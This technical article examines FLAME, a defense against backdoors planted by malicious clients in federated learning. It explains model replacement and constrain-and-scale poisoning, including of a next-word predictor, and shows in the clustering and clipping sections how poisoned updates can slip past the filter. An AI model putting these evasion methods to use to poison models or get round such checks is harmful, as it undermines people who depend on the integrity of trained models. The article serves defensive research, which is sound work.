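# Clustering Client Updates by Cosine Distance: FLAME and Related Backdoor Defenses in Federated Learning

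## Federated learning, backdoors and cosine distance

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate parties. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. The text and photos people create on their phones are good training data, but many are private. Federated learning lets a phone help train a next-word predictor without uploading the text.

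A participant in federated learning can send back a doctored model, and the server that combines the contributions cannot see how anyone produced theirs. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022) proposes a defense against one kind of doctoring, the backdoor. The server compares the directions of the contributions, keeps the one large group that points roughly the same way, and then limits their size and adds noise. The defense depends largely on whether the honest contributions form that group.

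### One round of federated averaging

One can treat a neural network as a single long vector of numbers called parameters. The image classifier in many of the experiments has about 2.7 million of them.

At the start of a round the server holds a global model G. It picks some clients at random and sends G to each. In a common test arrangement on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the server picks ten clients out of 100. Client i trains G for a few passes over its own data, ends up with a local model Wᵢ, and returns it. The server then averages the n local models it has received:

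new G = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

The next round starts from the result. It is often easier to think about what each client changed. The client update is the difference between the model that the client returns and the one that it received, uᵢ = Wᵢ − G, and in these terms the same rule reads:

new G = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

In McMahan and colleagues' original version, clients with more data have more weight in the average. Security researchers often drop this weighting. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defenses, that the server cannot check how much data a client has, so a malicious client could exaggerate the amount to gain influence. FLAME also weights all clients equally.

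### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and behave normally on all others. The input feature that activates it is called the trigger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds and made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such triggers semantic because they are natural features of the input. An artificial trigger is something the attacker adds, such as a white square in the corner of a picture.

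The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the data on a client the attacker controls, say by relabeling pictures of a 30 km/h speed limit as 80 km/h, and then train as usual. In federated learning this works poorly for a lone attacker, because averaging with the honest clients cancels most of the effect. But the attacker also controls how the client trains and what it sends to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this control in an attack they called model replacement. Suppose ten clients take part in a round, the current global model is G, and the attacker wants the new one to be X. Late in training, the honest updates nearly cancel out. The attacker therefore submits G + 10(X − G), and when the server averages the ten submissions, the result is roughly G + (X − G), which is X.

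In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a single attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The multiplier was 100 because the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way toward the average in each round. The backdoor faded after that round as honest clients continued training.

The server has little defense against this. The training data never reach it, and it cannot verify that a client followed the prescribed training. Testing a returned model on ordinary inputs is of limited use, because a competent backdoor does not show up on them and only the attacker knows the trigger. Some defenses give the server a small clean dataset. Fenaux and colleagues use 2,000 samples in one typical configuration. Dao and colleagues object that this assumption contradicts the privacy guarantee that leads people to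 adopt federated learning. FLAME needs no such data and judges each client only by comparing its parameters with those of the other clients.

FLAME in its ordinary form requires a server that can read every client's contribution, but a server does not always have that access. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets a server learn the combined result without seeing any single contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued in 2018 that it rules out inspecting individual models.

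### Angle and length

A vector has a length and a direction, and FLAME treats the two separately. For a vector a with components a₁, …, aₚ, the Euclidean length is

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₚ²)

and the Euclidean distance between two vectors a and b is the length of their difference, ‖a − b‖. Cosine distance measures direction alone. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₚbₚ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

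Whatever their lengths, two vectors have cosine distance 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at a right angle, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters. An honest client sends the update a = (4, 3) and an attacker sends b = (3, 4). Both have length 5. Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If the attacker multiplies b by ten and sends (30, 40), its length rises to 50 and its Euclidean distance from a rises from about 1.4 to about 45, but the cosine distance is 1 − 240/(5 × 50), which is still 0.04. A filter that uses only angles therefore cannot detect the scaling. It would detect an update such as (−3, 4), which has length 5 but is at a right angle to a.

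Nguyen and colleagues count it as an advantage that cosine distance does not depend on length, because an attacker cannot disturb the clustering by scaling. Strictly, this argument holds for updates, but their formula and pseudocode apply cosine distance to the whole local models W₁, …, Wₙ. If the global model G in the example is (100, 0), the honest client's whole model is (104, 3) and the attacker's is (103, 4), and the cosine distance between them is only 0.00005. After the tenfold scaling, the attacker's model is (130, 40) and the distance rises to 0.036. Scaling therefore changes the angle between whole models, and honest and poisoned models look nearly parallel as long as the updates are short compared with G.

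### Three types of poisoned model

Nguyen and colleagues sort poisoned models by how they differ from honest ones, and FLAME has one component for each type.

A wide-angle model points in a clearly different direction from the majority. An attacker produces one by training heavily on the backdoor, with a large share of poisoned data or many passes over it. The clustering step is meant to remove such models.

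A large-magnitude model, as in model replacement, points in nearly the same direction as the honest models but is much longer. Clustering by angle may well let it through. Clipping is meant to handle this case by scaling an update down so that its length does not exceed a bound.

The remaining type is close to the honest models in both angle and length. An attacker can produce it by shrinking the poisoned update, or by building the evasion into training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did the latter with a method they called constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker's model minimizes

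α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (anomaly loss)

The classification loss covers both ordinary and backdoor inputs, the anomaly loss penalizes whatever the server's detector would flag as unusual, and α sets the balance between the two losses. To counter this type of attack, FLAME adds random noise to the averaged model. A backdoor that had to stay so close to honest behavior should be weak enough for a little noise to erase.

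Nguyen and colleagues want the clustering step to remove the poisoned models with the greatest effect and leave the rest to clipping and noise. They say no filter could catch every attacker, since an attacker who controls both angle and length can make a poisoned model as hard to detect as desired. Whether the remaining models are harmless is an empirical question, and there is some reason for doubt. The constrain-and-scale models got past detectors that measured cosine similarity to the global model, and they still carried a working backdoor. According to Fenaux and colleagues, filtering and clipping work best against updates that deviate a lot from the honest average, while methods that remove backdoors from the finished model work best against updates that deviate little, so an adaptive attacker will look for a deviation in between that neither handles.

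### What the attacker may do

FLAME's threat model gives the attacker full control over k of the n clients in a round, where k < n/2, including their data, their training and the parameters they return. The attacker also knows exactly what the server does, including which defense it runs, but cannot control the server or the honest clients.

The condition k < n/2 is the honest-majority assumption, which is common in this field. With 20 clients, it allows up to nine attackers. Fenaux and colleagues use at most eight in their experiments because Krum, one of the other defenses they test, requires a slightly larger honest share. They also let the attacker see all the honest updates of the round before submitting anything, a capability not mentioned in the FLAME threat model.

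The assumption has to hold in each round. The server usually picks clients at random, so attackers who are a minority of the whole population can still make up half of the clients picked in a round. This is more likely when the server picks fewer clients.

### Non-IID data and density-based clustering

Honest clients' updates may not lie close together, even when most clients are honest. If every client's data were a random sample from one common source, and so independent and identically distributed (IID), their updates would point in broadly similar directions. Federated data are typically non-IID. Each client's dataset reflects one user, one place or one stretch of time, so the datasets come from different distributions.

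*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, distinguishes several ways clients' data can differ. People who write the same words have different stroke widths and slants. Some labels are common for one client and absent for another. For example, kangaroos are found only in Australia and in zoos, and certain emoji are used by only one demographic. Images with the same label can look very different, as houses do around the world. The same input can also have different labels, as when the natural next word depends on region. Finally, some clients have much more data than others.

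Researchers usually simulate only the uneven labels, by splitting a standard dataset so that each client gets too much of some classes and too little of others. Many draw the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α (unrelated to the α in the attacker's loss) makes the split more uneven. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set α to 0.9 and Dao and colleagues set it to 0.5, so their results come from settings of different difficulty.

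Differences between clients' data can greatly affect training even when nobody attacks. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested an extreme case in which each client had data from a single class, and found that accuracy fell by up to about 55%. They traced the drop to divergence between the clients' parameters. The same divergence can make honest clients hard to distinguish from attackers in a defense that compares directions. In the two-parameter example, a second honest client with unusual data might send (3, −4). This update is at a right angle to (4, 3), as is the suspicious update (−3, 4), so the server can't distinguish the two by their cosine distance to (4, 3). Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that federated learning exists partly to learn from unusual clients, so a server that rejects whatever looks odd loses some of that benefit.

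FLAME groups the clients using HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, and requires any cluster to contain more than half the clients in the round. Density-based algorithms treat each region where many points lie close together as a cluster and mark isolated points as outliers. They do not require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

### Measuring success

Almost all experiments on the subject measure backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defense should push backdoor accuracy toward zero and keep main-task accuracy where it would have been without an attack. Neither measure means much alone because, as Fenaux and colleagues point out, resetting the model to random parameters removes any backdoor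 along with everything else the model has learned.

Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, use the other common name, attack success rate, and count only triggered inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's target. Without that exclusion, even a clean model can score above zero. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel pattern meant to make the model label every image a bird, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

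Backdoor accuracy can also be measured on few test inputs. For the green cars and their other semantic triggers on CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues computed it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs. The baseline for main-task accuracy differs by task. On the Reddit word-prediction task in the FLAME experiments, the model is right 22.7% of the time with no attacker present, so 22.3% under FLAME is close to the best that could be expected.

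## How FLAME clusters client models

After each round of local training, the FLAME server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models, which gives 4,950 distances for 100 clients. HDBSCAN uses only these distances to label each client as a member of a cluster or as an outlier, and the server drops the outliers. FLAME doesn't use information from earlier rounds, so a client's earlier rejection has no effect on how it is labeled in the current round.

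FLAME runs HDBSCAN, a general-purpose clustering algorithm, with two unusual settings that together disable most of its functionality. This leaves a much simpler rule, which is stricter than the FLAME paper's description suggests.

### How HDBSCAN works

*Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) introduced HDBSCAN, an extension of an older algorithm called DBSCAN. DBSCAN links points that lie within a fixed radius ε of each other, provided each has enough neighbors inside that radius, and every linked group becomes a cluster. A single radius works badly when some clusters are tight and others loose. HDBSCAN in effect runs DBSCAN at every radius and selects the clusters that persist best as the radius shrinks.

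It begins by estimating how crowded the surroundings of each point are. The core distance of a point is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where the user chooses k. A point in a crowded region has a small core distance and an isolated point has a large one. The algorithm then replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two points with the mutual reachability distance:

m(a, b) = max{ core(a), core(b), d(a, b) }

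Suppose a and b lie 0.10 apart, a has core distance 0.05 and b has core distance 0.30. Their mutual reachability distance is then 0.30. Isolated points thus end up further from other points, while distances within crowded regions stay the same. According to the documentation of hdbscan, a Python library that implements the algorithm, this makes stray points less likely to link separate groups. The later steps join groups through their closest members, so a single stray point halfway between two groups could otherwise cause them to merge.

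Next, HDBSCAN treats the points as a network in which an edge of length m(a, b) joins each pair of points a and b. It then extracts the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 edges that connects all the points with the smallest total length. The later steps need only this tree, because deleting every edge longer than a given cut-off splits the tree into the same groups as the full network.

The algorithm uses the tree to build a hierarchy of groups. All points start in one group, called the root. The algorithm removes the longest edge, which splits the root in two, then keeps removing the next longest edge until every point is in its own group.

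Most of these splits only separate one or two points from a large group, so HDBSCAN uses the minimum cluster size to condense the hierarchy. If both parts of a split reach the minimum, they become new clusters. If only one part does, it continues as the same cluster and the other points drop out. If neither does, the cluster ends.

The condensed tree may still contain clusters inside clusters, and the algorithm has to choose between them. Campello and colleagues score each cluster C by its stability. They measure density as λ = 1/ε, so that λ rises as the cut-off distance falls, and define

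S(C) = sum over the points x in C of (λₓ − λ_C)

where λ_C is the density at which the cluster first appears and λₓ is the density at which x leaves it. A cluster scores highly if it holds many points over a long range of densities. Working from the smallest clusters upward, the algorithm compares each cluster with the best selection from the clusters inside it. A cluster with stability 5 loses to two subclusters with 3 and 4, but beats two with 2 each.

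Campello and colleagues define the selection problem over all clusters except the root, so their method never returns the whole dataset as a single cluster. This hardly matters in most applications, because such a result is of little use.

### The two settings

Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1 and min_samples, the library's name for k, to 1.

FLAME sets a large minimum cluster size to counter an attack in which the malicious clients split into two teams, one planting the backdoor and the other sending random models as decoys. In the paper's illustration, HDBSCAN with ordinary settings finds three clusters, and the server would then need to tell which one is honest. If a cluster must contain more than half the clients, there can be only one, and HDBSCAN labels the members of the two smaller groups as outliers. The same holds if the attacker plants several different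 backdoors at once. This is why FLAME uses HDBSCAN instead of k-means with two clusters, the method used by Auror, an earlier defense.

When the number of clients n is odd, n/2 + 1 is not a whole number, but the library accepts only whole numbers. Rounding down gives the smallest strict majority, for example 4 out of 7 clients.

### One neighbor: plain distance

Setting min_samples to 1 removes the density estimate. Campello and colleagues count a point as its own first neighbor, so with k = 1 every core distance is zero and m(a, b) equals d(a, b). The HDBSCAN implementation in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, follows the same convention.

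Some routines in the hdbscan library count neighbors differently. In *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*, McInnes, Astels and Healy request min_samples + 1 neighbors in these routines, so that k = 1 means the nearest other point. The result is the same, because neither a's nor b's distance to its nearest neighbor can exceed d(a, b), so d(a, b) is still the largest of the three terms.

With plain distances, the hierarchy is the one that statisticians call single linkage, where the distance between two groups is the distance between their two closest members. Single linkage depends only on the order of the distances. Replacing each cosine distance by the corresponding angle, for example, would change every number and no group. For the same reason it does no harm that cosine distance is not a true metric, although Campello and colleagues state their method for metrics. (Three vectors in a plane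 at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, so the direct route is longer than the detour.)

However, FLAME does not protect against bridges between groups, because a client can join a group by being close to one member, even if it is far from the rest.

The min_samples setting is also easy to get wrong in a reimplementation. If the user omits it, the library sets it to the minimum cluster size, which here is just over half the clients. Every client in the resulting cluster would then need to have about half of all clients within the cut-off distance. This is arguably a better test of belonging to a majority, but it differs from the filter in the FLAME paper.

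### A majority minimum: at most one cluster

The large minimum cluster size disables HDBSCAN's stability-based cluster selection. A split counts only if both parts have at least n/2 + 1 members, which would require n + 2 clients in total, so no split ever counts. At each step, either one part is large enough and continues as the same cluster, or neither is and the cluster ends. The condensed tree therefore contains only the root cluster, and there are no others to choose from.

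But McInnes's HDBSCAN library removes the root from the list of candidate clusters unless the user turns on the allow_single_cluster option, which is off by default. The scikit-learn version does the same. With only FLAME's two settings, the list is empty, so every client becomes an outlier and the server would have no models left to average. FLAME therefore needs this third setting to work in either library, and Nguyen and colleagues do not mention it.

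With the option on, the root becomes the selected cluster, but not all clients necessarily pass. When the root is the only cluster, both libraries keep a point in it only if the point stays until the highest density at which any point leaves. They label points that leave earlier as outliers.

FLAME's filter is therefore equivalent to a rule that doesn't use density or stability. The rule raises a cut-off distance gradually from zero, linking any two clients whose distance does not exceed it. As soon as one linked group contains more than half the clients, the rule keeps that group and rejects everyone else. Among all groups containing a majority of clients, it selects the one that minimizes the longest link needed to connect the group.

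### An example with seven clients

Take seven clients, A to G, of which F and G are malicious. (In this example G is a client and not the global model.) The minimum cluster size is 4. The minimum spanning tree is a chain with these edges:

A–B 0.10, B–C 0.12, C–D 0.15, D–E 0.30, E–F 0.60, F–G 0.05

HDBSCAN removes the edges from the longest down.

| Edge removed | Length | Parts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
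| E–F | 0.60 | A, B, C, D, E and F, G | F and G drop out |
| D–E | 0.30 | A, B, C, D and E | E drops out |
| C–D | 0.15 | A, B, C and D | Neither part has 4 members, so the cluster ends |

FLAME keeps A, B, C and D, the last group with at least four members. It rejects the two attackers, F and G, even though they are closer to each other than any other pair in the tree, because two clients are not a majority.

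It also rejects E, one of the five honest clients, so the false-positive rate is 20%. E is 0.30 from D, twice the distance from C to D, but the size of this gap doesn't affect the decision. If the edge D–E had length 0.151, the group A to D would still reach four members first, at a cut-off of 0.15, and E would still be rejected.

The surviving group can also be spread out. Cosine distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 correspond to angles of about 26, 28 and 32 degrees. If the updates turn the same way at each step, these angles add up to 86 degrees between A and D, a cosine distance of 0.93. FLAME would keep both and reject E, which is only 0.30 from D.

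An attacker can use this to get a poisoned model into the group. The model only has to come close enough to one member, or to another poisoned model that is already close enough to one, before the group reaches its majority. It does not have to resemble the average honest model.

### The account in FLAME's appendix

Nguyen and colleagues describe the clustering differently in an appendix and say they follow the library's implementation. In their account, HDBSCAN treats every group in the hierarchy with at least n/2 + 1 members as a candidate. It then computes a stability value for each candidate from the length of its edge and the number of points it covers. The candidate with the most homogeneous density becomes the majority cluster.

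In both the library and the appendix, the result is one group containing a majority of the clients, but the group chosen can differ. The seven-client example has three candidates: all seven clients, the five clients A to E, and the four clients A to D. The library treats these as successive stages of one shrinking cluster and always selects the last stage, A to D. In the appendix they are competing clusters, and a larger one can be selected.

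The appendix does not give a formula for stability, but one can apply the standard definition to each candidate as if it were a separate cluster. The group of seven clients appears at λ = 0 and splits at λ = 1/0.60 = 1.67, so its stability is 7 × 1.67 = 11.7. The stability is 5 × (3.33 − 1.67) = 8.3 for the group of five and 4 × (6.67 − 3.33) = 13.3 for the group of four, A to D. The group of four has the highest stability, and the library also selects it.

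If the edge D–E shrinks from 0.30 to 0.17, E is almost as close to its neighbor as D is. The five clients' score then rises to 5 × (5.88 − 1.67) = 21.1, and the four clients' score falls to 4 × (6.67 − 5.88) = 3.1. On this reading of the appendix, FLAME would keep E, but the library rejects it.

So the appendix describes a more lenient filter than the library provides. Its filter depends on how far a client lies from the group, whereas the library's version stops at the first majority. Anyone who uses the appendix to estimate how many honest clients FLAME rejects will probably guess too low.

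One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues partly shows how their code worked. When exactly half the clients were malicious, FLAME accepted all the models. The tightest-majority rule predicts this if the honest and malicious clients form two separate groups. Each group has n/2 members, one short of the minimum, so the first group large enough contains every client. With allow_single_cluster off, HDBSCAN would have labeled every client an outlier. Their code must therefore have turned the option on or accepted all clients whenever HDBSCAN found no cluster. The experiment can't show whether the code followed the library's rule or the appendix, because with two equal halves the full set is the only candidate under either.

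### Rejecting clients when nobody attacks

The rule cannot detect that a round has no attackers. Suppose F and G in the example are honest clients with unusual data, and all the distances stay the same. FLAME still rejects the same three of the seven clients, although all seven are honest.

With an even number of clients n, the majority cluster can be as small as n/2 + 1, so FLAME may reject up to n/2 − 1 clients, or 49 out of 100. How many it rejects depends on how the linked groups grow as the cut-off rises. The majority cluster always forms when two groups merge, neither of which had a majority. If a group of 50 out of 100 clients gains one more, FLAME keeps 51. If two groups of 40 merge, it keeps 80. Single linkage tends to produce one large group that absorbs outlying clients a few at a time, which suggests that bare majorities will be common.

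FLAME can almost never keep every client. With 100 clients, it does so only if the last merge joins two groups of exactly 50. Barring exact ties between distances, if the number of clients n is odd, FLAME rejects at least one in every round, because two groups without a majority contain at most n − 1 clients in total. This happens even if all clients are honest and their data come from the same distribution.

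Stopping at the first majority fits poorly with FLAME's stated aims. Nguyen and colleagues want the clustering to minimize false positives, and they criticize earlier defenses that always divide the clients into two groups and discard the smaller one, since these reject many honest clients when no attacker is present. FLAME does not force a division into two groups, but its stopping rule has much the same fault.

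Rejecting an honest client is less serious than accepting a malicious one, and the average of 51 honest models may be nearly as good as the average of 100. But FLAME is more likely to reject honest clients whose data differ from everyone else's, because their models join the linked group late or not at all, and this may happen round after round. Whether the first group to form is honest depends on how the honest models are spread, which the settings cannot control.

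### The same rule with a single radius

The simpler description also explains a shortcut in the FLAME paper. Nguyen and colleagues built a private version in which two servers each hold a random-looking share of every client's model and compute the result together, so neither sees the model. Building a minimum spanning tree this way is very inefficient, so they replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN and used a binary search to find a suitable radius.

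DBSCAN is generally cruder than HDBSCAN because it applies one radius to the whole dataset, but this should matter little for FLAME, which needs only one group. Campello and colleagues show that a version of DBSCAN with radius ε gives the same groups as cutting the single-linkage hierarchy of mutual reachability distances at ε. The smallest radius at which a majority group exists will find the group FLAME needs, and an exact search for that radius would give the same answer as HDBSCAN with FLAME's settings.

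Nguyen and colleagues report that the substitution causes a negligible loss of accuracy. But on CIFAR-10 the private version removed every poisoned model, while only 86.2% of the models accepted by the standard version were honest. If both versions apply the tightest-majority rule to the same distances, the private one should not have an advantage. The gap could come from the precision of the search, the number of neighbors that DBSCAN required, or differences between the runs.

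### Whole models or updates

FLAME's formula computes the cosine distance between whole models, but scaling is guaranteed to leave the angles unchanged only between updates.

Nguyen and colleagues do not make clear whether FLAME compares the clients' full models Wᵢ or their differences from the global model. They refer to angles between "model updates", but they use the term loosely, and in their section on privacy they call Wᵢ itself a client's local update. Their pseudocode explicitly subtracts the global model in the clipping step but not in the clustering step.

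The choice makes a large difference once G is much longer than the updates. The small angle between two whole models then depends on how far apart the updates end. To a good approximation,

d(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) ≈ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² / (2‖G‖²)

where uᵢ = Wᵢ − G is client i's update, and one ignores any part of the updates that lies along G itself. The right-hand side is the squared Euclidean distance between the two updates, divided by a constant. Since single linkage uses only the order of the distances, clustering whole models by cosine distance is nearly the same as clustering the updates by Euclidean distance. The length of an update, which cosine distance was supposed to remove, comes back in.

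A small example shows the effect. Let the global model be (100, 0, 0), and let five clients send back models with these updates:

| Client | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| P, honest | (0, 6, 0) | 6.0 |
| Q, honest | (0, 6, 1) | 6.1 |
| R, honest | (0, 12, 1) | 12.0 |
| X, malicious | (0, 1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Y, malicious | (0, 1, 3) | 3.2 |

The honest updates point in nearly the same direction, but R's is twice as long, perhaps because R trained for more steps. The malicious updates are short and point elsewhere. The minimum cluster size is 3. These are the distances that matter:

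| Pair | Between updates | Between whole models |
|---|---|---|
| Q–R | 0.0034 | 0.0018 |
| P–R | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| X–Y | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| P–Q | 0.014 | 0.00005 |
| Q–X | 0.41 | 0.0013 |

When the clustering uses updates, R links to Q at a distance of 0.0034 and to P at 0.0035. P, Q and R form a majority of the five clients, so FLAME keeps them and rejects both attackers. The nearest malicious update is much farther away, at 0.41.

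When FLAME clusters whole models, P links to Q and X links to Y, both at a distance of 0.00005. The next link, between Q and X at 0.0013, joins the two pairs into a group of four, and FLAME stops there. It keeps both attackers and rejects R, an honest client, because R's update is long. Clustering whole models instead of updates reverses the result for the attackers, even though the clients, algorithm and settings are the same.

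Comparing whole models helps against poisoned updates that the attacker has scaled up, but fails against short ones that point the wrong way. An attacker who knows whether the server compares whole models or updates can choose the kind of poisoned update that the server is worse at detecting, though a short update also does less damage per round.

The problem grows as training proceeds, because honest updates get shorter and G dominates more. Nguyen and colleagues measured this shortening on three datasets. Rounding may then become an issue, since numbers just below 1 in the common 32-bit format are about 0.00000006 apart. If the updates are a thousandth as long as G and at right angles to each other, the distance between two whole models is about 0.000001, which is only about 17 times that spacing. If they are a ten-thousandth as long, the distance is smaller than the spacing, and rounding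 errors would determine which clients the server keeps. Subtracting G before computing the distances avoids this loss of precision.

A reimplementation can also go wrong in how it passes the distances to the hdbscan library. By default, the library treats each row of its input as a point and computes Euclidean distances between rows. To make it use a table of cosine distances directly, the user has to set the metric to "precomputed". Without that setting, the library still accepts the table and returns labels, but it groups clients by how similar their rows of distances are. Two implementations of FLAME can therefore reject different clients even when both use a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1 and set min_samples to 1.

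## Clipping, noise and the backdoor-free proof

Poisoned models may remain in the group that the filter accepts. FLAME therefore shortens the long updates, averages the results and adds random noise to every parameter of the average. Nguyen and colleagues justify these steps with two theorems that use differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how to hide one person's data in a published result. The steps are simple and plausible, but the theorems give them almost no support at the settings that FLAME uses.

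### Clipping at the median length

The server measures the length of each client's update, eᵢ = ‖Wᵢ − G‖, and takes the median of all n lengths. This median is the clipping bound S_t for round t. It includes the clients that the filter rejected. The server then replaces each remaining model by

G + (Wᵢ − G) · min(1, S_t / eᵢ)

An update no longer than S_t stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length S_t and keeps its direction.

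Suppose five clients send two-parameter updates and the filter compares the directions of the updates.

| Client | Update | Length | Filter | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (4, 3) | 5 | keeps | (4, 3) |
| B, honest | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | keeps | (3.6, 4.8) |
| C, honest | (0, 4) | 4 | rejects | – |
| D, malicious | (20, 21) | 29 | keeps | (4.14, 4.34) |
| E, malicious | (0, −7) | 7 | rejects | – |

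D points between A and B, so these three form the first majority. The five lengths in order are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 29, so S_t = 6. Clipping multiplies D's update by 6/29. The average of the three clipped updates is (3.91, 4.05), close to the average of A and B alone, (3.8, 3.9). Without clipping, the average of the three would have been (9.2, 9.6).

Finally, the server adds Gaussian noise to the average, with standard deviation σ = λS_t, where λ is a fixed noise factor. With λ = 0.01, σ is 0.06, and one draw might move the average to (3.95, 3.98). The server adds this noisy average to G to get the next global model.

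### How far attackers can move the median

If fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median update length must lie between the shortest and longest honest lengths, because most of the updates are honest. An update a million times too long therefore affects the median no more than one slightly longer than all the others.

This is why the server includes the rejected clients when it computes the median length. If the filter had kept only A, D and E, the median of their lengths would have been an attacker's, and the attackers could have raised it at will. The median over all five clients stays at 6.

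The attackers can still move the median within the range of honest lengths. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, the median of all the lengths lies between the 50th and 51st of the 60 honest lengths, counting from the shortest, if all the attackers send very long updates, and between the 10th and 11th if they all send very short ones. Raising the bound S_t also raises the noise, because the noise has standard deviation σ = λS_t. The longest update that the server allows is therefore always 1/λ times σ.

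Clipping at the median update length predates FLAME. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) used it in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* to protect clients' privacy. They conceded that, strictly speaking, publishing results based on an exact median violates privacy, because the median reveals a little about the clients. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) avoids this. Each client sends one extra bit indicating whether its update is within the current bound, and the server adds noise to the share of clients within the bound before adjusting it.

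A bound that adapts to the updates makes sense because typical update lengths change during training. Nguyen and colleagues observed them falling, but *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) tracks them on six federated tasks and finds that they rise on some and fall on others.

Clipping at the median has a drawback even when nobody attacks, since it shortens about half of all updates. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a bias that never disappears, and shows that varying the quantile over time can control it. The example concerns ordinary gradient descent, but FLAME also clips at a fixed quantile. The clients with the longest updates lose influence in every round, and some of them may be honest clients with unusual data.

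### How large the noise is

Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for image classification and word prediction, and to 0.01 for detecting intrusions in Internet of Things (IoT) traffic. Because the noise affects every parameter, its total length over p parameters is about σ√p. This is 1.6 times S_t for the image model (2.7 million parameters), 4.5 times for the word model and 7 times for the IoT model. Even with these small values of λ, the server therefore adds a random vector in each round that is longer than any client's clipped update.

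That vector spreads over all directions, so very little of it lies along any particular one. Suppose one of the 60 averaged updates is poisoned and points entirely in the direction that carries the backdoor. Clipping and averaging reduce it to S_t/60, or about 0.017 S_t. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.001 S_t in the image model, which is 17 times smaller, and 0.01 S_t in the IoT model, which is similar in size. A real attacker could not devote the whole update to the backdoor, because it must also resemble the honest clients' updates. Still, the noise does not obviously overwhelm a poisoned update that passes the filter, so guaranteeing that it does would require a proof.

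### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the outcome of a random procedure. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% more likely with the record than without it. A nonzero δ allows a small probability of exceeding this limit. If the datasets differ in k records, the limit becomes a factor of e^(kε), so forty records at ε = 0.1 can make an outcome about 55 times as likely.

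To apply this to backdoors, let a record be everything that one client contributes, and let E be the set of models that contain the backdoor. If training without the attacker would produce such a model once in a thousand runs, then training with the attacker at ε = 0.1 produces one at most 1.1 times in a thousand runs.

A common way to achieve differential privacy is to add Gaussian noise to the result. The sensitivity Δ is the largest distance between the results for two datasets that differ in one record. The classical formula for the noise is

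σ = (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

FLAME's noise factor λ is this formula with Δ left out.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 in the FLAME paper states that an (ε, δ)-differentially private model with clipping bound S_t is "backdoor-free" if the server adds Gaussian noise with σ = λS_t, where λ = (1/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)). Nguyen and colleagues define a backdoor-free model as one with a sufficient level of differential privacy, but they do not say what level is sufficient, and the theorem sets no upper limit on ε.

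1. Take D as the honest data and D′ as the poisoned data. Differential privacy makes training likely to give the same result on both, so the backdoor disappears.
2. A server that held all the data could calculate Δ and choose the noise by the classical formula.
3. A federated server does not have the data. But adding noise with standard deviation σᵢ = λΔᵢ to each local model has the same effect as adding noise once to the average, with variance σ² = λ² · (1/n²) · (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²).
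4. Sensitivity should grow with the length of an update, so replace (1/n²)(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) by S_t². This gives σ = λS_t.

Theorem 2 is meant to explain why filtering and clipping reduce the noise that the server needs. It states that poisoned models have high sensitivity if they point far away from the honest ones or are very long. The proof uses a linear model, whose output is the product of a weight vector w and an input x:

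f(w; x) = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

An attacker can change the output by changing the length of w or the angle θ between w and x. Removing models with wide angles and shortening long ones should therefore reduce the sensitivity of the remaining models and the amount of noise needed.

### The published privacy values

Nguyen and colleagues use ε = 3705 for image classification, 395 for IoT traffic and 4191 for word prediction, and call these standard parameters. By comparison, Geyer and colleagues allowed a total of ε = 8 for a training run.

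The paper does not state δ, but rearranging the formula for λ gives it:

δ = 1.25 · exp(−(λε)² / 2)

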